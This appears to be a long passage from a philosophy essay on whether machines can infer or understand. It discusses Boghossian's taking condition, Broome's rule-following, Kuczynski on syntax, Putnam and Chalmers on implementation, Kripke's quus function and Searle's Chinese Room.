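The philosopher Declan Smithies, in *Inference Without the Taking Condition*, is not persuaded by the tennis player example. The player hits a backhand partly because he believes the ball is coming to his left. That belief combines with his conditional intention to produce a new intention, to hit a backhand now. This looks to Smithies like an inference, though one too quick for the player to think through consciously. Boghossian could deny that it is an inference because the player takes nothing to support anything, but that would assume the condition in dispute. Smithies has removed the example that was meant to show that a taking could guide a conclusion directly, but he admits he has not shown that it never could.

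Tacit takings cause a further difficulty. According to Smithies, an intuition can stop the ingress regress only because it is a conscious experience of something seeming true. If the taking in an everyday inference is tacit, the reasoner is at most disposed to have that experience, and Smithies denies that the disposition can justify anything. So most inferences people make lack the state that stops the regress.

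Smithies also thinks the condition excludes too many reasoners. A toddler who hears the front door open says "Dada!", and a dog may fetch a ball to play with whoever is arriving. He finds it implausible to deny that they can know who is at the door, and he does not see how they could know except by inference. Neither needs to think the sound supports anything. Boghossian conjectures that children grasp a general notion of "follows from" at about three or four, when they learn to distinguish appearance from reality, but this toddler is younger than that.

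On Smithies's description, the toddler may only associate the sound with her father. If so, she might say "Dada!" even when he is already sitting beside her. A child who instead looked round for somebody else would be combining the sound with other information. Kornblith draws a similar contrast between two animals. A frog that swallows a lead pellet as if it were a fly will keep swallowing pellets. The piping plover, a ground-nesting bird, pretends to have a broken wing to lure predators away from its nest, but if it learns that a particular animal is harmless, it stops pretending when that animal comes near. Kornblith counts the plover's behavior as reasoning. Boghossian does not, because he doubts that the plover has enough control to have done otherwise, though he is reluctant to rely much on claims about minds we understand poorly.

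Even adults infer things without conscious thought. In another of Smithies's examples, you go to bed wondering how a friend will react to a forecast of rain, and wake up knowing that she will cancel your bicycle ride. Boghossian says that the person in a similar case just has an intuition, which earlier beliefs caused but did not justify. Smithies answers that you know she will cancel only if you knew the facts that led you to think so. If you had only guessed that she hates rain, you would not know that she will cancel. Your new belief depends on the old ones for its justification, as we expect of an inference.

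People also respond to reasons in many ways that are not inferences. A child can choose chocolate ice cream because she likes it, feel sad because she has lost a toy, or believe that the sky is blue because it looks blue. She need not represent any of these reasons as a reason. Smithies asks why inference should be different. Boghossian replies that when the sky looks blue, the experience already presents it as blue, so the child only has to accept this, whereas the belief that it rained last night does not present the streets as wet. Smithies accepts this difference but does not see why it should make a taking necessary for inference. Boghossian's reply also doesn't explain the child's sadness about the toy, since the belief that the toy is lost does not already contain the sadness.

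Smithies's most damaging objection concerns the case that made the taking condition attractive. Suppose the depressive takes the fact that he is having fun to support the claim that the world is full of suffering, and by some odd association this makes him believe that he is the King of Spain. He has not inferred that he is the king. Now suppose the same kind of association makes him believe that the world is full of suffering. He has not inferred this either, although he takes the premise to support the conclusion and this causes him to believe it. So the condition is not enough to distinguish inference from association. Boghossian concedes in a footnote that the taking must cause the conclusion "in the right way", but he does not explain what that way is. Smithies cannot explain it either, and he suspects that inference may be too basic to define. But if both sides must leave the right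 sort of causation unexplained, the need to distinguish inference from association is no reason to adopt the taking condition.

### Broome's dispositions

The philosopher John Broome tries to specify the right sort of causation. He holds that reasoning means operating on the contents of one's beliefs by following a rule, and that following a rule means acting on a special kind of disposition. Broome (2012), in *Comments on Boghossian*, compares two ways of arriving at 125. Someone asked to pick a number at random may say "125", and so may someone asked to add 67 and 58. Only the second person's answer seems right relative to a rule of arithmetic. Broome means that the person, whatever they feel, treats the answer as something that could be wrong, and would stop thinking it right if they checked it and got a different result. A number picked at random can't be checked in this way.

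An answer can seem right without being right. Broome (2016), in *Responses*, describes a person who adds up a long column of figures several times and gets different totals. If one total comes up much more often than the others, it is right according to the person's own rule, and the others are slips. The rule itself may be mistaken, but a pupil who consistently gets 1004 when adding 2 to 1000 is following a rule of his own and is still reasoning. Philip Pettit, in *Broome on reasoning and rule-following*, objects that this does not explain what makes someone a follower of one rule and not another, a problem raised by Wittgenstein and Saul Kripke.

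On Broome's account, Nadia does not need a separate thought that the premises support the conclusion. Her disposition to draw the conclusion, and for doing so to seem right to her, amounts to implicitly taking the premises to support it. She does not have to consult a disposition before acting on it, so the egress regress does not arise. She also does not need to think she has a reason to follow the rule. Broome compares her to people who avoid stepping on the lines in the pavement. Stepping on a line seems wrong to them, although they may think they have no reason to avoid the lines.

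Boghossian objects that following a rule is supposed to explain why people have the dispositions they have, and that a disposition cannot explain itself. Broome replies that only circumstances and dispositions ever cause behaviour, so guidance by a rule cannot be anything more. That reply seems fair on the view that a brain is a physical system, but Boghossian suspects that no natural process could amount to inference.

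A greater difficulty is that the disposition might itself work in the wrong way. Smithies takes an example from the philosopher John Turri, in which a random fault in Wilt's brain makes his belief that the lettuce has wilted cause a belief that the Patriots will win twelve games this season. Broome says his account rules out deviant causes of this kind, because a reasoner has to operate on the contents of the premises by following a rule. If the football belief does not seem right to Wilt relative to any rule, he has not reasoned.

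But suppose the fault also makes the step from lettuce to football seem right to Wilt every time he checks. He now has the steady disposition that Broome describes. Broome could say that Wilt is reasoning by a bizarre rule, but that treats a brain fault as a train of thought. Or he could say that the fault causes the belief without Wilt operating on anything. That sounds correct, but it relies on the idea of "operating on contents", which needs explaining as much as "inferring" did.

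*Inferential transitions* defines a bare inferential transition as a step between sentence-like mental representations that is guided by a rule built into the mind's architecture. A transition is rich if the thinker is also disposed to endorse it. On this account, a step caused by a random fault presumably does not count as inference because no built-in rule guides it, while the leap to Fermat's theorem that Boghossian's creature is wired to make presumably does. Counting that leap will seem wrong to anyone who agrees with McHugh and Way, in *Broome on Reasoning*, that inferring something that follows is different from inferring it because it follows.

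### What a machine would need

These accounts set very different standards for a machine. Boghossian and Pettit discuss machines briefly. The rest of the table takes what the philosophers wrote about people and applies it to machines.

| Account | What a machine would need in order to infer |
| --- | --- |
| Taking as intuition (Boghossian) | A conscious seeming that the premises support the conclusion, and control over its own reasoning |
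| Taking as a representation that need not be conscious | A representation of that support, available to the system as a whole |
| Rule-following (Broome) | A disposition to reach the conclusion by a rule, and to withdraw it if a check fails |
| No taking (Smithies) | The right causal dependence between states that have content |

Boghossian explicitly excludes machines, on the grounds that we don't hold them responsible for their reasoning, though we may hold their designers, builders or users responsible. But he is describing only the kind of inference that interests him, and he allows that people may use the word for something else when they talk about machines. Smithies's reply about children applies here too. We do not blame toddlers for their mistakes, but it does not follow that they never infer. If responsibility is not the test, the remaining test is the conscious seeming. That would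 be hard to detect in a language model, which might write "I can see that this follows" only because it has learned from text in which people write such things.

The second standard does not require consciousness. Boghossian quotes Pettit's argument that simple robots cannot reason because they cannot ask whether two propositions are consistent and let the answer guide what they believe. The zoo's computer cannot do this, because it cannot represent its rule about elephants as a good one. A language model can write out an assessment of whether its conclusion follows, and sometimes changes the conclusion afterwards. The model meets the standard only if the assessment affects the conclusion. People often explain their choices by reasons that played no part in them, and a model might do the same. A researcher could test this by altering the assessment and seeing whether the conclusion changes.

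A computer also answers the egress regress more clearly than the tennis player does. A program can find the stored line "P supports Q", find P, and write Q, without storing another line about how to use that line. Boghossian would be unlikely to welcome this example, because it is the kind of automatic process he contrasts with reasoning. But the example suggests that the regress depends on requiring the reasoner to perform every step in the way a person performs an action.

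Broome's standard seems easier to meet, since an answer can seem right without any feeling. A payroll program that calculates every salary twice and discards results that disagree has a disposition a little like the one he describes. A language model that rechecks a proof and retracts a bad step comes closer, because it can treat the step as a mistake relative to a rule. But McHugh and Way quote a fuller definition from Broome's 2013 book, in which the beliefs that start active reasoning are conscious. If he means that strictly, neither machine reasons unless it is conscious.

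Smithies requires the least of a reasoner. If he is right, the first premise of the argument against machines is false, because a thinker can infer without recognising, or even seeming to recognise, that the premises support the conclusion. But on his view the states involved must still belong to the thinker, not just to a mechanism inside it. He suggests that this may require their content to be accessible to consciousness, which would again exclude a machine with no conscious states. Without that condition, the zoo's computer may already infer that Fred is an animal, provided its stored marks have content and its programmer's rule connects them in the right way.

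## Whether a machine that responds to shapes follows rules of inference

The zoo's computer prints "Fred is an animal" because of the shapes of the marks it receives, or because of the voltages it uses in their place. Kuczynski argues that it therefore does not follow a rule of inference, and that neither does a machine that applies a formal rule such as detachment. If he is right, such a machine does not meet even Smithies's undemanding standard, because it never responds to the logical form of its premises.

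### From shape to logical form

Kuczynski's argument has six steps:

1. Physical shape does not settle syntax. A mark of any shape could have any syntactic structure in some language.
2. Syntax is an aspect of semantics. The syntax of a sentence consists of the more general facts about what its words mean.
3. Logical form, which determines what follows from a sentence, also depends on what its words mean.
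4. So only something sensitive to meaning can respond to logical form.
5. A machine driven by shapes is not sensitive to meaning.
6. So it does not respond to logical form, and does not compute in the sense that matters to a theory of thought.

In support of the first step, Kuczynski imagines a language in which the ink marks "Bob snores" mean that if penguins liked classical music, they would prefer Bach to Beethoven. The marks are the same as in English, but "Bob" is not a name in this language. He also imagines a volcano that happened to make the sound "snow is white" 50,000 years ago. The sound was not a sentence, so it had no syntax.

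The second step is more controversial. A reader can see that the aardvark argument is good without knowing who Fred is, but does need to know that "Fred" names an individual. If "Fred" meant *and*, the premise would be the gibberish "And is an elephant". Kuczynski considers being a name a very general kind of meaning, so anyone who knows a sentence's syntax already knows something about its semantics. Fodor had compared a symbol's syntax to the geometry of a key, which determines which locks the key opens. Kuczynski thinks this comparison fits a symbol's shape but not its syntax.

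Other philosophers share his doubt. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computation in Physical Systems*, a common objection to defining computation as the manipulation of syntax is that it is hard to say what makes two marks the same type of symbol without mentioning what they mean. The philosopher Stephen Stich tried to avoid mentioning meaning by proposing that a system contains syntax if its states correspond to the types in some grammar and generalisations about those types explain its behaviour. A mark would then be a name because the system treats it as one, and a machine could have syntax without semantics. Kuczynski would presumably reply that such a mark only behaves like a name.

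He accepts that people compute and that they may do so unconsciously, as Noam Chomsky supposes in his theory of grammar and David Marr in his theory of vision. But he denies that computing could be the foundation of thought, because he thinks nobody can compute without already understanding a good deal.

### Adding 172 and 35

Children learn to add 172 and 35 by writing one number under the other. Under 2 and 5 they write 7. Under 7 and 3 they write 0 and carry a 1, which they add to the remaining 1 to get 2, so the answer is 207. Someone with a table showing which digit to write under which others could do all this without knowing what any digit stands for. A machine could do the same, and on the usual view it would be adding.

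Kuczynski disagrees. If "1" named Plato and "2" meant *elephant*, the line "172 + 35 = 207" would have the same shape but be false or meaningless. The line is also false in base 8, where the columns stand for ones, eights and sixty-fours. In base 8, "172" means 122 and "35" means 29, and their sum, 151, is written "227". No procedure can determine from the shape of a line alone whether it is true.

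He concludes that the method of adding in columns is a conditional: if "1" stands for one, "+" stands for addition and so on, then lines with certain shapes are true. To add by this method, something must both produce marks of the right shape, which a windmill could do, and recognise that the conventions are in force and that the line therefore states a truth.

Most people who add in columns do not seem to recognise anything so elaborate. Kuczynski answers that a process can be automatic without being mechanical. A driver may stop at a red light without thinking about it, but has still seen the light and knows what it means. Similarly, adding 172 and 35 in columns takes less thought than working out from the concepts involved that they must make 207, but the person still has to recognise the digits and remember what they stand for. He grants that Turing machines compute if "compute" means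 *simulate operations driven by logic*.

Kuczynski is right that writing a true line is different from knowing that it is true, since a photocopier can do the first. But his account of what the person does leads back to Carroll's regress. The person must combine three things: lines of a certain shape are true if the numerals have their usual meanings, the numerals do have those meanings, and this line has that shape. Concluding from these that the line is true is itself an inference. If making that inference required recognising the bearing of yet another conditional, nobody could ever finish an addition. Kuczynski could reply that some recognitions are basic and need no further recognition, but he would then have to explain why a machine's basic operations cannot play the same part.

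### Responding to syntax without knowing it

A vending machine measures a coin's weight and diameter without any concept of money. These properties alone do not determine the coin's value, since a disc identical to a pound coin might be worthless in another country. Yet a machine built for British coins reliably gives a pound's worth of chocolate for a pound, because in Britain a coin's weight and diameter correspond to its value.

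Fodor's defenders can say the same about computers. The first step of Kuczynski's argument concerns all possible languages, but a computer has to work in only one. Its designers can use certain shapes only as names and others only as predicates. Its circuits then respond to differences in shape that correspond to differences in syntax, and the computer doesn't need to know about that correspondence.

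This reply shows that the fourth step is ambiguous. "Sensitive to meaning" could mean *knowing what the symbols mean*. But Kuczynski's examples show what people must know to tell that an argument is good, not what a device needs to treat good and bad arguments differently. The phrase could also mean *responding to differences that go with differences in meaning*. The fourth step is then plausible, but the fifth is false, because a well-designed computer is sensitive in this way.

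Kuczynski anticipates the reply, often made by defenders of the computational theory, that the meaning of mental symbols is "coded" in their shapes. He answers that a correspondence between shape and meaning is not enough unless knowledge of it drives the symbols. After all, a vending machine will accept a worthless disc of the right size and weight. And if everyone agreed to swap the meanings of "or" and "and", the zoo's computer would go on printing the same marks.

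A person who had not heard about the swap would carry on too but, unlike the zoo's computer, could be told about it. That is a good reason to say that the person grasps something the computer does not. It does not show that every machine that responds to shapes must be so inflexible, because an engineer could write a program that changed how it handled "or" when it received an announcement, and that program would still be responding to shapes.

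### Searle on syntax and physics

Kuczynski thinks that marks have syntax only if they have meaning. Searle (1990), in *Is the Brain a Digital Computer?*, argues that they have syntax only if someone treats them as having it. Engineers call a device a digital computer if its states can count as 0s and 1s, whatever it is made of. Searle cites the philosopher Ned Block's description of how to build the basic components of a computer from cats, mice and cheese. Engineers define a carburettor by a physical effect, which limits the materials it can be made from.

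Searle argues that if something is a computer whenever its states can be treated as 0s and 1s, then everything is a computer. The molecules in the wall behind him are moving in so many ways that some pattern among them must match the structure of WordStar, a word-processing program. He thought a stricter definition of computation could probably avoid this absurd result. The objection he considered deeper is that "syntax", unlike "mass", does not name a physical feature. A rock might be shaped like a chair, but it functions as a chair only if somebody sits on it or regards it as one. Similarly, we might discover that events in a brain have the same pattern as a program, but they would be a computation only if someone interpreted them as one.

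Searle argues that a person doing long division consciously follows the steps, which explains what the person writes, while a computer only behaves *as if* it were following them. Dennett had hoped to avoid the need for an inner reader who interprets the symbols by dividing a task into ever simpler ones. To multiply six by eight, a machine adds six to itself seven times. To do that, it converts the numbers to binary, and in the end it only prints and erases 0s and 1s, which seems to require no intelligence. Searle objects that a voltage is a 0 only if someone interprets it that way. A computer's user can do this, but a brain has no user to interpret its states.

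Bozşahin (2018), in *Computers Aren't Syntax All the Way Down*, gives a reason to think that the bottom level can operate without outside direction. Turing defined his machine partly by the basic actions of reading, writing, moving left or right and changing state. Bozşahin points out that these actions are not syntactic and "need no external executive". Although someone has to choose to call a voltage "0", a switch will flip regardless of what the voltage is called.

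Searle's position also differs from Kuczynski's in a way that affects Searle's better-known argument, the Chinese Room. That argument assumes that a computer has syntax and concludes that this does not give it semantics. If Kuczynski is right that syntax is part of semantics, nothing could have syntax without having some semantics. Searle wrote in 1990 that he had been wrong to take the computer's syntax for granted.

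### Why a wall does not run a word processor

Hilary Putnam had offered a detailed proof of a similar claim in 1988. He argued that every ordinary object implements every finite-state automaton, an abstract machine with a finite list of states and rules for moving between them. The Stanford Encyclopedia illustrates this with a rock that passes through four temperatures as it warms in the morning sun. If we label the first and third temperatures "0" and the second and fourth "1", the rock goes through the sequence 0, 1, 0, 1, like a circuit that keeps reversing its own output. With suitable labels, it could match any other sequence.

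Chalmers (1996), in *Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?*, replies that the labels describe only what happened to the rock on one occasion. To implement the automaton, an object in a state labelled "0" must be disposed to go into a state labelled "1", however it got into the first state. The rock fails this test, because in the evening it would have cooled down instead. The object must also have the right dispositions for all the automaton's other rules, including those that are not used on a particular run. For example, a calculator must be disposed to print 207 when someone enters 172 + 35, even if nobody has ever entered that sum.

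Chalmers found that these conditions were not strict enough. A program that tests whether a number is prime but prints 0 whatever the result has the same outputs as a simple device that always prints 0. If the device also has a dial and keeps a record of everything typed into it, one can label its states so that it meets the conditions for implementing the program. Chalmers therefore also requires the object to have separate parts that correspond to the parts of the automaton's state and affect one another in the way the automaton specifies. The memory cells of a computer running WordStar meet this requirement, but Chalmers thinks the molecules in Searle's wall almost certainly do not.

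The remaining false cases are objects in which every part records the previous state of every other part, so that an object with three parts triples in size at each step. After 100 steps it would be about 5 × 10⁴⁷ times its original size. Such an object is unlikely ever to exist, but Chalmers thinks that even an imaginary one should not count, and he left finding a better condition to others. Neal Anderson and Gualtiero Piccinini proposed one in 2024. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, they require each physical state to carry exactly as much information about the course of the computation as the abstract state it realises. The rock's temperature carries too much, because it distinguishes the first 0 from the second.

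Bishop (2002), in *Counterfactuals cannot count*, answers Chalmers with a weaker claim than Putnam's, namely that over a limited period, every object open to its surroundings goes through the same series of states as a given automaton running a given program on a given input. Bishop is arguing against the idea that running a program could produce feelings or visual experiences, and it is at least puzzling how a feeling could depend on what would have happened if the input had been different. Inference does depend on this, since Kornblith's plover differed from the frog in how it would respond to new information. Chalmers similarly says that a videotape of his life would go through the same sequence as he did without being a cognitive system.

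He concedes that an observer has some choice, since most objects implement several automata at once. But whether an object implements a particular one is a matter of fact. This answers the wall example and narrows Searle's deeper objection. Searle agreed that we could discover a pattern of events in the brain that matches a program, and denied only that the pattern would be a computation without someone to interpret it. A critic can accept his use of the word "computation" and still insist that the pattern, including what would have happened with other inputs, is as objective as the workings of a carburettor.

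### One circuit, two rules

An objective pattern may still not settle which rule of logic a machine follows. *The False Dichotomy Between Causal Realization and Semantic Computation* (Miłkowski, 2017) discusses Oron Shagrir's example of a circuit with two inputs and one output, each of which can be at a high or a low voltage. The output is high when both inputs are high and low otherwise.

| Voltages in | Voltage out | If high means true | If low means true |
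| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| high, high | high | true, true gives true | false, false gives false |
| high, low | low | true, false gives false | false, true gives true |
| low, high | low | false, true gives false | true, false gives true |
| low, low | low | false, false gives false | true, true gives true |

The third column is the rule for "and", and the fourth is the rule for "or". Chalmers's conditions do not decide between these readings, because the circuit behaves lawfully on both and would do so with any inputs. The circuit is a physical version of Kuczynski's language in which "or" and "and" are swapped, and it supports his view that shapes alone do not determine logical form. Adding a circuit that turns high into low and low into high does not by itself decide between the readings, because that circuit means "not" on both.

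Miłkowski suggests looking at what the circuit is connected to. If it takes signals from two detectors and a high output triggers some action, the circuit would naturally be read as "and", with the system acting when both detectors have found something. This reading assumes that a detector sends a high voltage when it has found something rather than when it has found nothing, which an investigator would have to check with further experiments.

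Programs raise a similar question. The philosopher Michael Rescorla imagines two societies that use the same program to find the largest number that divides both 115 and 20. The program prints "5", which is correct in the society that counts in tens. In the other, which counts in thirteens, "115" means 187 and "20" means 26, and 5 divides neither of them. Miłkowski replies that the second society has misunderstood the programming language. The language's official definition provides only the digits 0 to 9 for ordinary numbers, and counting in thirteens requires three more. The programmers' tests would also confirm what they intended. But he admits that a society that counted in eights would need no extra digits, and nothing in the machine would determine whether "100" meant a hundred or sixty-four.

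So causal conditions rule out nearly all the deviant interpretations. What the designers intended, how people use the machine and what its parts respond to can exclude others. Kuczynski is right that meaning must play some part. But that does not show that the machine itself must know the meanings, since the facts that settle the interpretation may lie partly outside it.

### Plus and quus

The philosopher Saul Kripke used a more radical example in his 1982 book on Wittgenstein. He invented a function called "quus", which he wrote as ⊕:

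- *x* ⊕ *y* = *x* + *y*, if *x* and *y* are both less than 57
- *x* ⊕ *y* = 5, otherwise

| *x* | *y* | *x* plus *y* | *x* quus *y* |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 20 | 30 | 50 | 50 |
| 56 | 56 | 112 | 112 |
| 57 | 1 | 58 | 5 |
| 172 | 35 | 207 | 5 |

Suppose that somebody has never added a number as large as 57. All their past answers fit addition, but they also fit "quaddition", a function that matches addition when both numbers are below 57 and otherwise gives 5. Kripke asked what makes it true that the person was adding and not "quadding", and explored the sceptical answer that nothing does.

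Ross (1992), in *Immaterial Aspects of Thought*, draws a different conclusion:

1. When people add, they are doing something that is definitely addition. What they do in a single case is of a form that would give the right answer for any other numbers.
2. No physical process is definite in this way. Whatever it produces, it fits addition no better than it fits some other function that gives a different answer somewhere.
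3. So no physical process is the whole of adding, and a machine never adds.

Ross writes that a machine "adds the way puppets walk". In his view, it gives reliable answers without really adding, just as a flight simulator gives pilots real training without anyone flying. He applies the same argument to detachment and other rules of inference. He argues that a person who reasons by detachment uses a form that preserves truth in every case, and so cannot equally well be using a form that sometimes fails.

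Chalmers's conditions rule out the claim that an ordinary calculator computes the original quus function. A calculator that quadded would need a mechanism that changed the result for numbers of 57 and above. An engineer can open an ordinary calculator and see that it has none, even if nobody has ever typed in a number that large. Ross avoids this objection by using a function that differs from addition only for numbers the machine cannot handle. If the calculator can handle only eight digits, its behavior fits addition, but it also fits a function that gives the sum for numbers of up to eight digits and 5 for all longer ones. The engineer could reply that with more components of the same sort the calculator would go on giving correct sums, since it treats every column alike. Ross could ask why adding more of the same components is the right way to extend it. It is the simplest way, but he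 would deny that simplicity makes it a physical fact that the machine was adding all along.

People have limits too, since nobody can add two numbers with a trillion digits each. Ross regards limits of memory and lifespan as accidental because they do not affect the form of what the person is doing. Someone who thinks a calculator adds would like to say the same about its eight-digit limit. Ross can reject this only because he is sure that people's thoughts have a definite form and that physical processes do not.

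Another answer is Piccinini's view that a computing system is a mechanism with a function, meaning something it is supposed to do. On this view, a calculator that prints 5 for 172 + 35 has malfunctioned, whereas on a purely causal account it has correctly computed something else. So its function can make it an adding machine even though its behaviour also fits other rules. But Piccinini explains functions by what they contribute to the goals of organisms, and the calculator's function is to help people add. Ross would ask what makes their goal definitely addition and not quaddition.

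His own answer is that if we only simulate addition and detachment, then nobody has ever proved a theorem or reasoned validly. He also thinks the claim that people do not really add undermines itself. To make it, a person has to think of addition, and not of quaddition or anything else, and so must have at least one thought of the definite kind they are denying.

This is a strong reply to someone who says that no thought is ever definite. It is weaker against someone who accepts that people add and thinks that physical facts make this true. Those facts might include how people learned to count, how they would correct a mistake, and how other people would correct them. Ross insists that no such facts could rule out every rival function. His examples show that a list of answers cannot do so. It is a much larger claim that the whole physical history of a person and a community cannot do so either,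 and he supports it mainly by extending the same examples.

### The comparison with neurons

Neurons fire in response to chemical and electrical conditions, not to meaning. Searle quotes a classic study of the frog's eye, which describes nerve fibres that fire when a sharp edge of any shape moves into view and stops. So "brain" can replace "machine" in Kuczynski's argument. A pattern of firing that is part of a thought about elephants could have played some other part in a differently organised brain, just as the marks "Bob snores" could have meant something about penguins. If a system whose every step depends on physical properties cannot respond to logical form, then neither can a brain. In that case, either people do not reason, or their reasoning depends on more than their brains, or brains have something that machines lack.

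Ross takes the second option. He explicitly applies his argument to brain states and concludes that people are "not just concrete physical objects". He allows that thought may need a physical medium, but holds that no brain process or function relating brain states is the whole of it. This is consistent, but the argument then supports a difference between people and machines only for those willing to believe that something non-physical does part of the thinking.

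Kuczynski cannot accept that solution, because he holds that mental events are brain events, or that brain events realise them, and that the laws of physics alone decide what a brain does. He also rejects the idea that a brain event could have two separate and complete causes, one physical and the other an awareness of good reasoning. He thinks that if awareness plays a part, it must itself be a brain state. So he can say that a person who infers is in a physical state that is also a recognition that the premises support the conclusion, and that this state helps to cause the conclusion.

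That would be a relevant difference if no machine could be in such a state, but his argument does not show that none could. It shows at most that moving marks around does not automatically amount to recognising anything, which is also true of moving ions around in a brain. In a note he allows that a machine might be engaging in cognitive processes for some reason unconnected with the shapes it manipulates. In another he grants, though he doubts it, that brain research might show that thinking consists of operations driven entirely by the shapes of symbols in the brain. He says this would not directly support the computational theory, because a computation is a judgement and not a manipulation of shapes. But if such operations could be judgements in a brain, he needs some further reason to deny that they could be judgements in a chip.

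Searle argues that brains differ from computers because specific processes in the brain cause thoughts and experiences, as other processes cause digestion. When someone sees an approaching car, light striking the retina sets off a series of electrochemical reactions that ends in a conscious visual experience. A computer model of vision produces symbols, such as the sentence "There is a car coming toward me", which somebody has to read. In his view, a program has no causal powers beyond those of the hardware that runs it, so it cannot explain how anything comes to have a mind.

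If this is correct, the fact that neurons respond only to physical properties does not show that people cannot reason, because Searle requires neurons to produce meaning, not to respond to it. But computer hardware has physical powers too, and showing that the program adds nothing to them does not show what they can produce. Chalmers sees no relevant difference between causal relations among silicon chips and those among neurons. To settle the matter in Searle's favour, someone would have to find out which properties of neurons produce thoughts and show that chips lack them. Searle says that the details of neurophysiology matter "desperately", but he does not say which ones.

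## Whether symbols can have meaning for the machine

Searle thinks that brains produce meaning and that programs do not. Something can mean *elephant* in two ways. The word on the sign outside Fred's pen has what philosophers call derived meaning, because it means *elephant* through people's use of it. If everyone forgot how to read, it would just be paint on a board. Nadia's thought that Fred is an elephant seems to be about elephants whether or not anybody interprets it, so it has original meaning. *Mental Representation and Meaning* quotes Haugeland's remark that comparing thoughts with words does not help explain how thoughts can mean anything, because words get their meanings from thoughts.

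The marks in the zoo's computer have derived meaning because the keepers can read them. The argument against machines also depends on the claim that these marks mean nothing to the computer itself.

### The Chinese Room

*Minds, Brains, and Programs* (Searle, 1980) begins with a program that Roger Schank and his colleagues at Yale wrote to answer questions about stories. In one story, a man orders a hamburger in a restaurant. It arrives burned to a crisp, and he storms out without paying. Readers infer that he did not eat the hamburger, though they are not told this. Schank's program could reach the same answer because it stored general information about restaurants. Some AI researchers claimed that such a program literally understood the story.

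Searle, who knows no Chinese, imagines himself in a locked room. People outside pass in three batches of Chinese writing, along with rules in English for which shapes to pass out in response to which others. Unknown to him, they call the first batch a script, the second a story and the third questions, and they call what he returns answers. After a while his answers are as good as a native speaker's. They also give him stories and questions in English, and he answers those equally well, but they are the only ones he understands.

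The argument runs as follows:

1. If running a certain program were enough for understanding Chinese, anyone who ran it would understand Chinese.
2. Searle, in the room, runs the program.
3. He does not understand a word of Chinese.
4. So running that program is not enough. Since he could follow any other program in the same way, no program is enough.

Searle writes that when he answers in English, he makes "various inferences from the content of the story". When he answers in Chinese, he only matches shapes, so he may report that the man did not eat the hamburger without having inferred it.

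Searle denies that anything understands solely because it runs the right program, which is a narrower conclusion than people often suppose. He accepts that machines can think, because people are machines of a kind, and that a man-made machine with the right causal powers could think too, perhaps using a different chemistry from ours. He also denies that computers understand a little, the way he understands a little German. He thinks their understanding is zero, like an adding machine's.

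### The systems reply

Some researchers at Berkeley replied that the man in the room is only part of a system that also includes the rule book, the scratch paper and the stored symbols, and that the whole system understands Chinese. If so, the first premise is false, because a person can carry out a program's steps without being the thing that understands.

Searle answered that he could memorise the rules and symbols and do all the work in his head, even outdoors. The whole system would then be inside him, and he still would not understand Chinese. In *Comments on Searle's "Minds, Brains and Programs"* (1980), John McCarthy called the man Mr Hyde and the process he carries out Dr Jekyll. Everyone agrees that Hyde does not understand Chinese. McCarthy thought that Jekyll does, provided that the process meets certain other conditions for understanding.

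Searle found this absurd. He argued that the part of him that understands English knows that "hamburger" refers to hamburgers, whereas the supposed Chinese part knows only which squiggle follows which. He added that if the right inputs, outputs and program were enough for understanding, his stomach might understand too, because one can describe digestion as information processing.

The comparison with the stomach is weak. On Chalmers's account of what it takes to run a program, a stomach would need parts disposed to respond correctly to every possible question about the restaurant, and it has none. The memorising answer also has a gap, because it assumes that Searle understands whatever a part of him understands. In *Bayesian Models*, an interview with 3:16, the philosopher Michael Rescorla describes how the visual system estimates an object's size from the light that reaches the eye. He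 calls this an inference, though the perceiver neither carries it out nor notices it. If he is right, part of a person can make an inference that the person does not make. So Dr Jekyll may exist, but this is not evidence that he does. The only evidence that Jekyll understands is that his answers are good, and the argument is about whether good answers are enough.

### The robot reply

Researchers at Yale suggested putting the computer inside a robot with a television camera, arms and legs. Its symbols would then be connected to hamburgers as well as to other symbols. Searle first replied that by adding causal relations with the outside world, the researchers had given up the claim he was attacking, that manipulating symbols is enough for understanding. He then imagined himself inside the robot. Some of the Chinese symbols now come from the camera, and some of those he passes out move the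 robot's legs, but he doesn't know this. He is still following rules about shapes, so he thinks the robot understands nothing.

This answer depends on the one about memorising. Searle's ignorance of the camera matters only if he is the one who is supposed to understand, and the defender of the robot can again say that he is only a part of it. No single neuron in Nadia's head knows that her eyes are pointing at an elephant. Searle admits that we would find it irresistible to credit a robot with a mind if it behaved just like a person and we knew nothing more about it. He thinks we would stop doing so if we learned that a formal program explained everything it did. But Nadia has thoughts even though her neurons explain everything she does.

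### Getting meaning from the world

The robot reply resembles causal theories of content, on which a state gets its original meaning from the things that cause it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Theories of Mental Content* gives the rough idea that a symbol in the mind means dogs because dogs cause it to occur. But a blow to the head might also cause the symbol, which does not mean *blow to the head*. The frog that swallows lead pellets raises the same difficulty. If its signal for food means whatever sets it off, the signal means *fly or pellet*, and the frog never makes a mistake. Some theorists therefore appeal to function. They say the signal is for detecting flies, because catching flies kept the frog's ancestors alive, so the frog is mistaken when it swallows a pellet.

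Suppose the zoo installs a scale in Fred's pen, and any load above three tonnes makes the computer store the line "Fred is in". On the simplest causal theory, the line now has some meaning apart from what the keepers read into it. On a functional theory this is less clear, because the engineers decided what the scale was for, and the line's meaning may derive from them. A machine that had learned which signals to rely on would have a better claim to original meaning.

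The philosopher Fred Dretske argued in a 1985 lecture, "Machines and the Mental", that computers lacked connections between their symbols and the things the symbols stand for. A computer may store the information that dogs are animals, but the sight of a dog has never made it produce the symbol for dogs. Larry Hauser objects to this account in an essay in *Why Isn't My Pocket Calculator a Thinking Thing?* (Hauser and Rapaport, 2005). Helen Keller could neither see nor hear, and he thinks it absurd to conclude that most of the words in her books meant little or nothing to her. Numbers raise a different problem, since nobody can see the number two and it does not cause anything.

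A causal theorist might say that to mean two by "2", one has to be able to apply the symbol to pairs of things in the world. Hauser replies that his pocket calculator can count key presses, so it passes that test and means two by the binary numeral "10". He accepts this result, but anyone who rejects it will have to require more than a causal link for meaning.

### Rapaport's syntactic semantics

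The computer scientist William Rapaport looks for meaning inside the system. In "Semantics as Syntax" (American Philosophical Association, *APA Newsletter on Philosophy and Computers*, 2017), he asserts that syntax is the same as semantic content. The article opens with Searle's question of whether anyone was really willing to say this "straight out".

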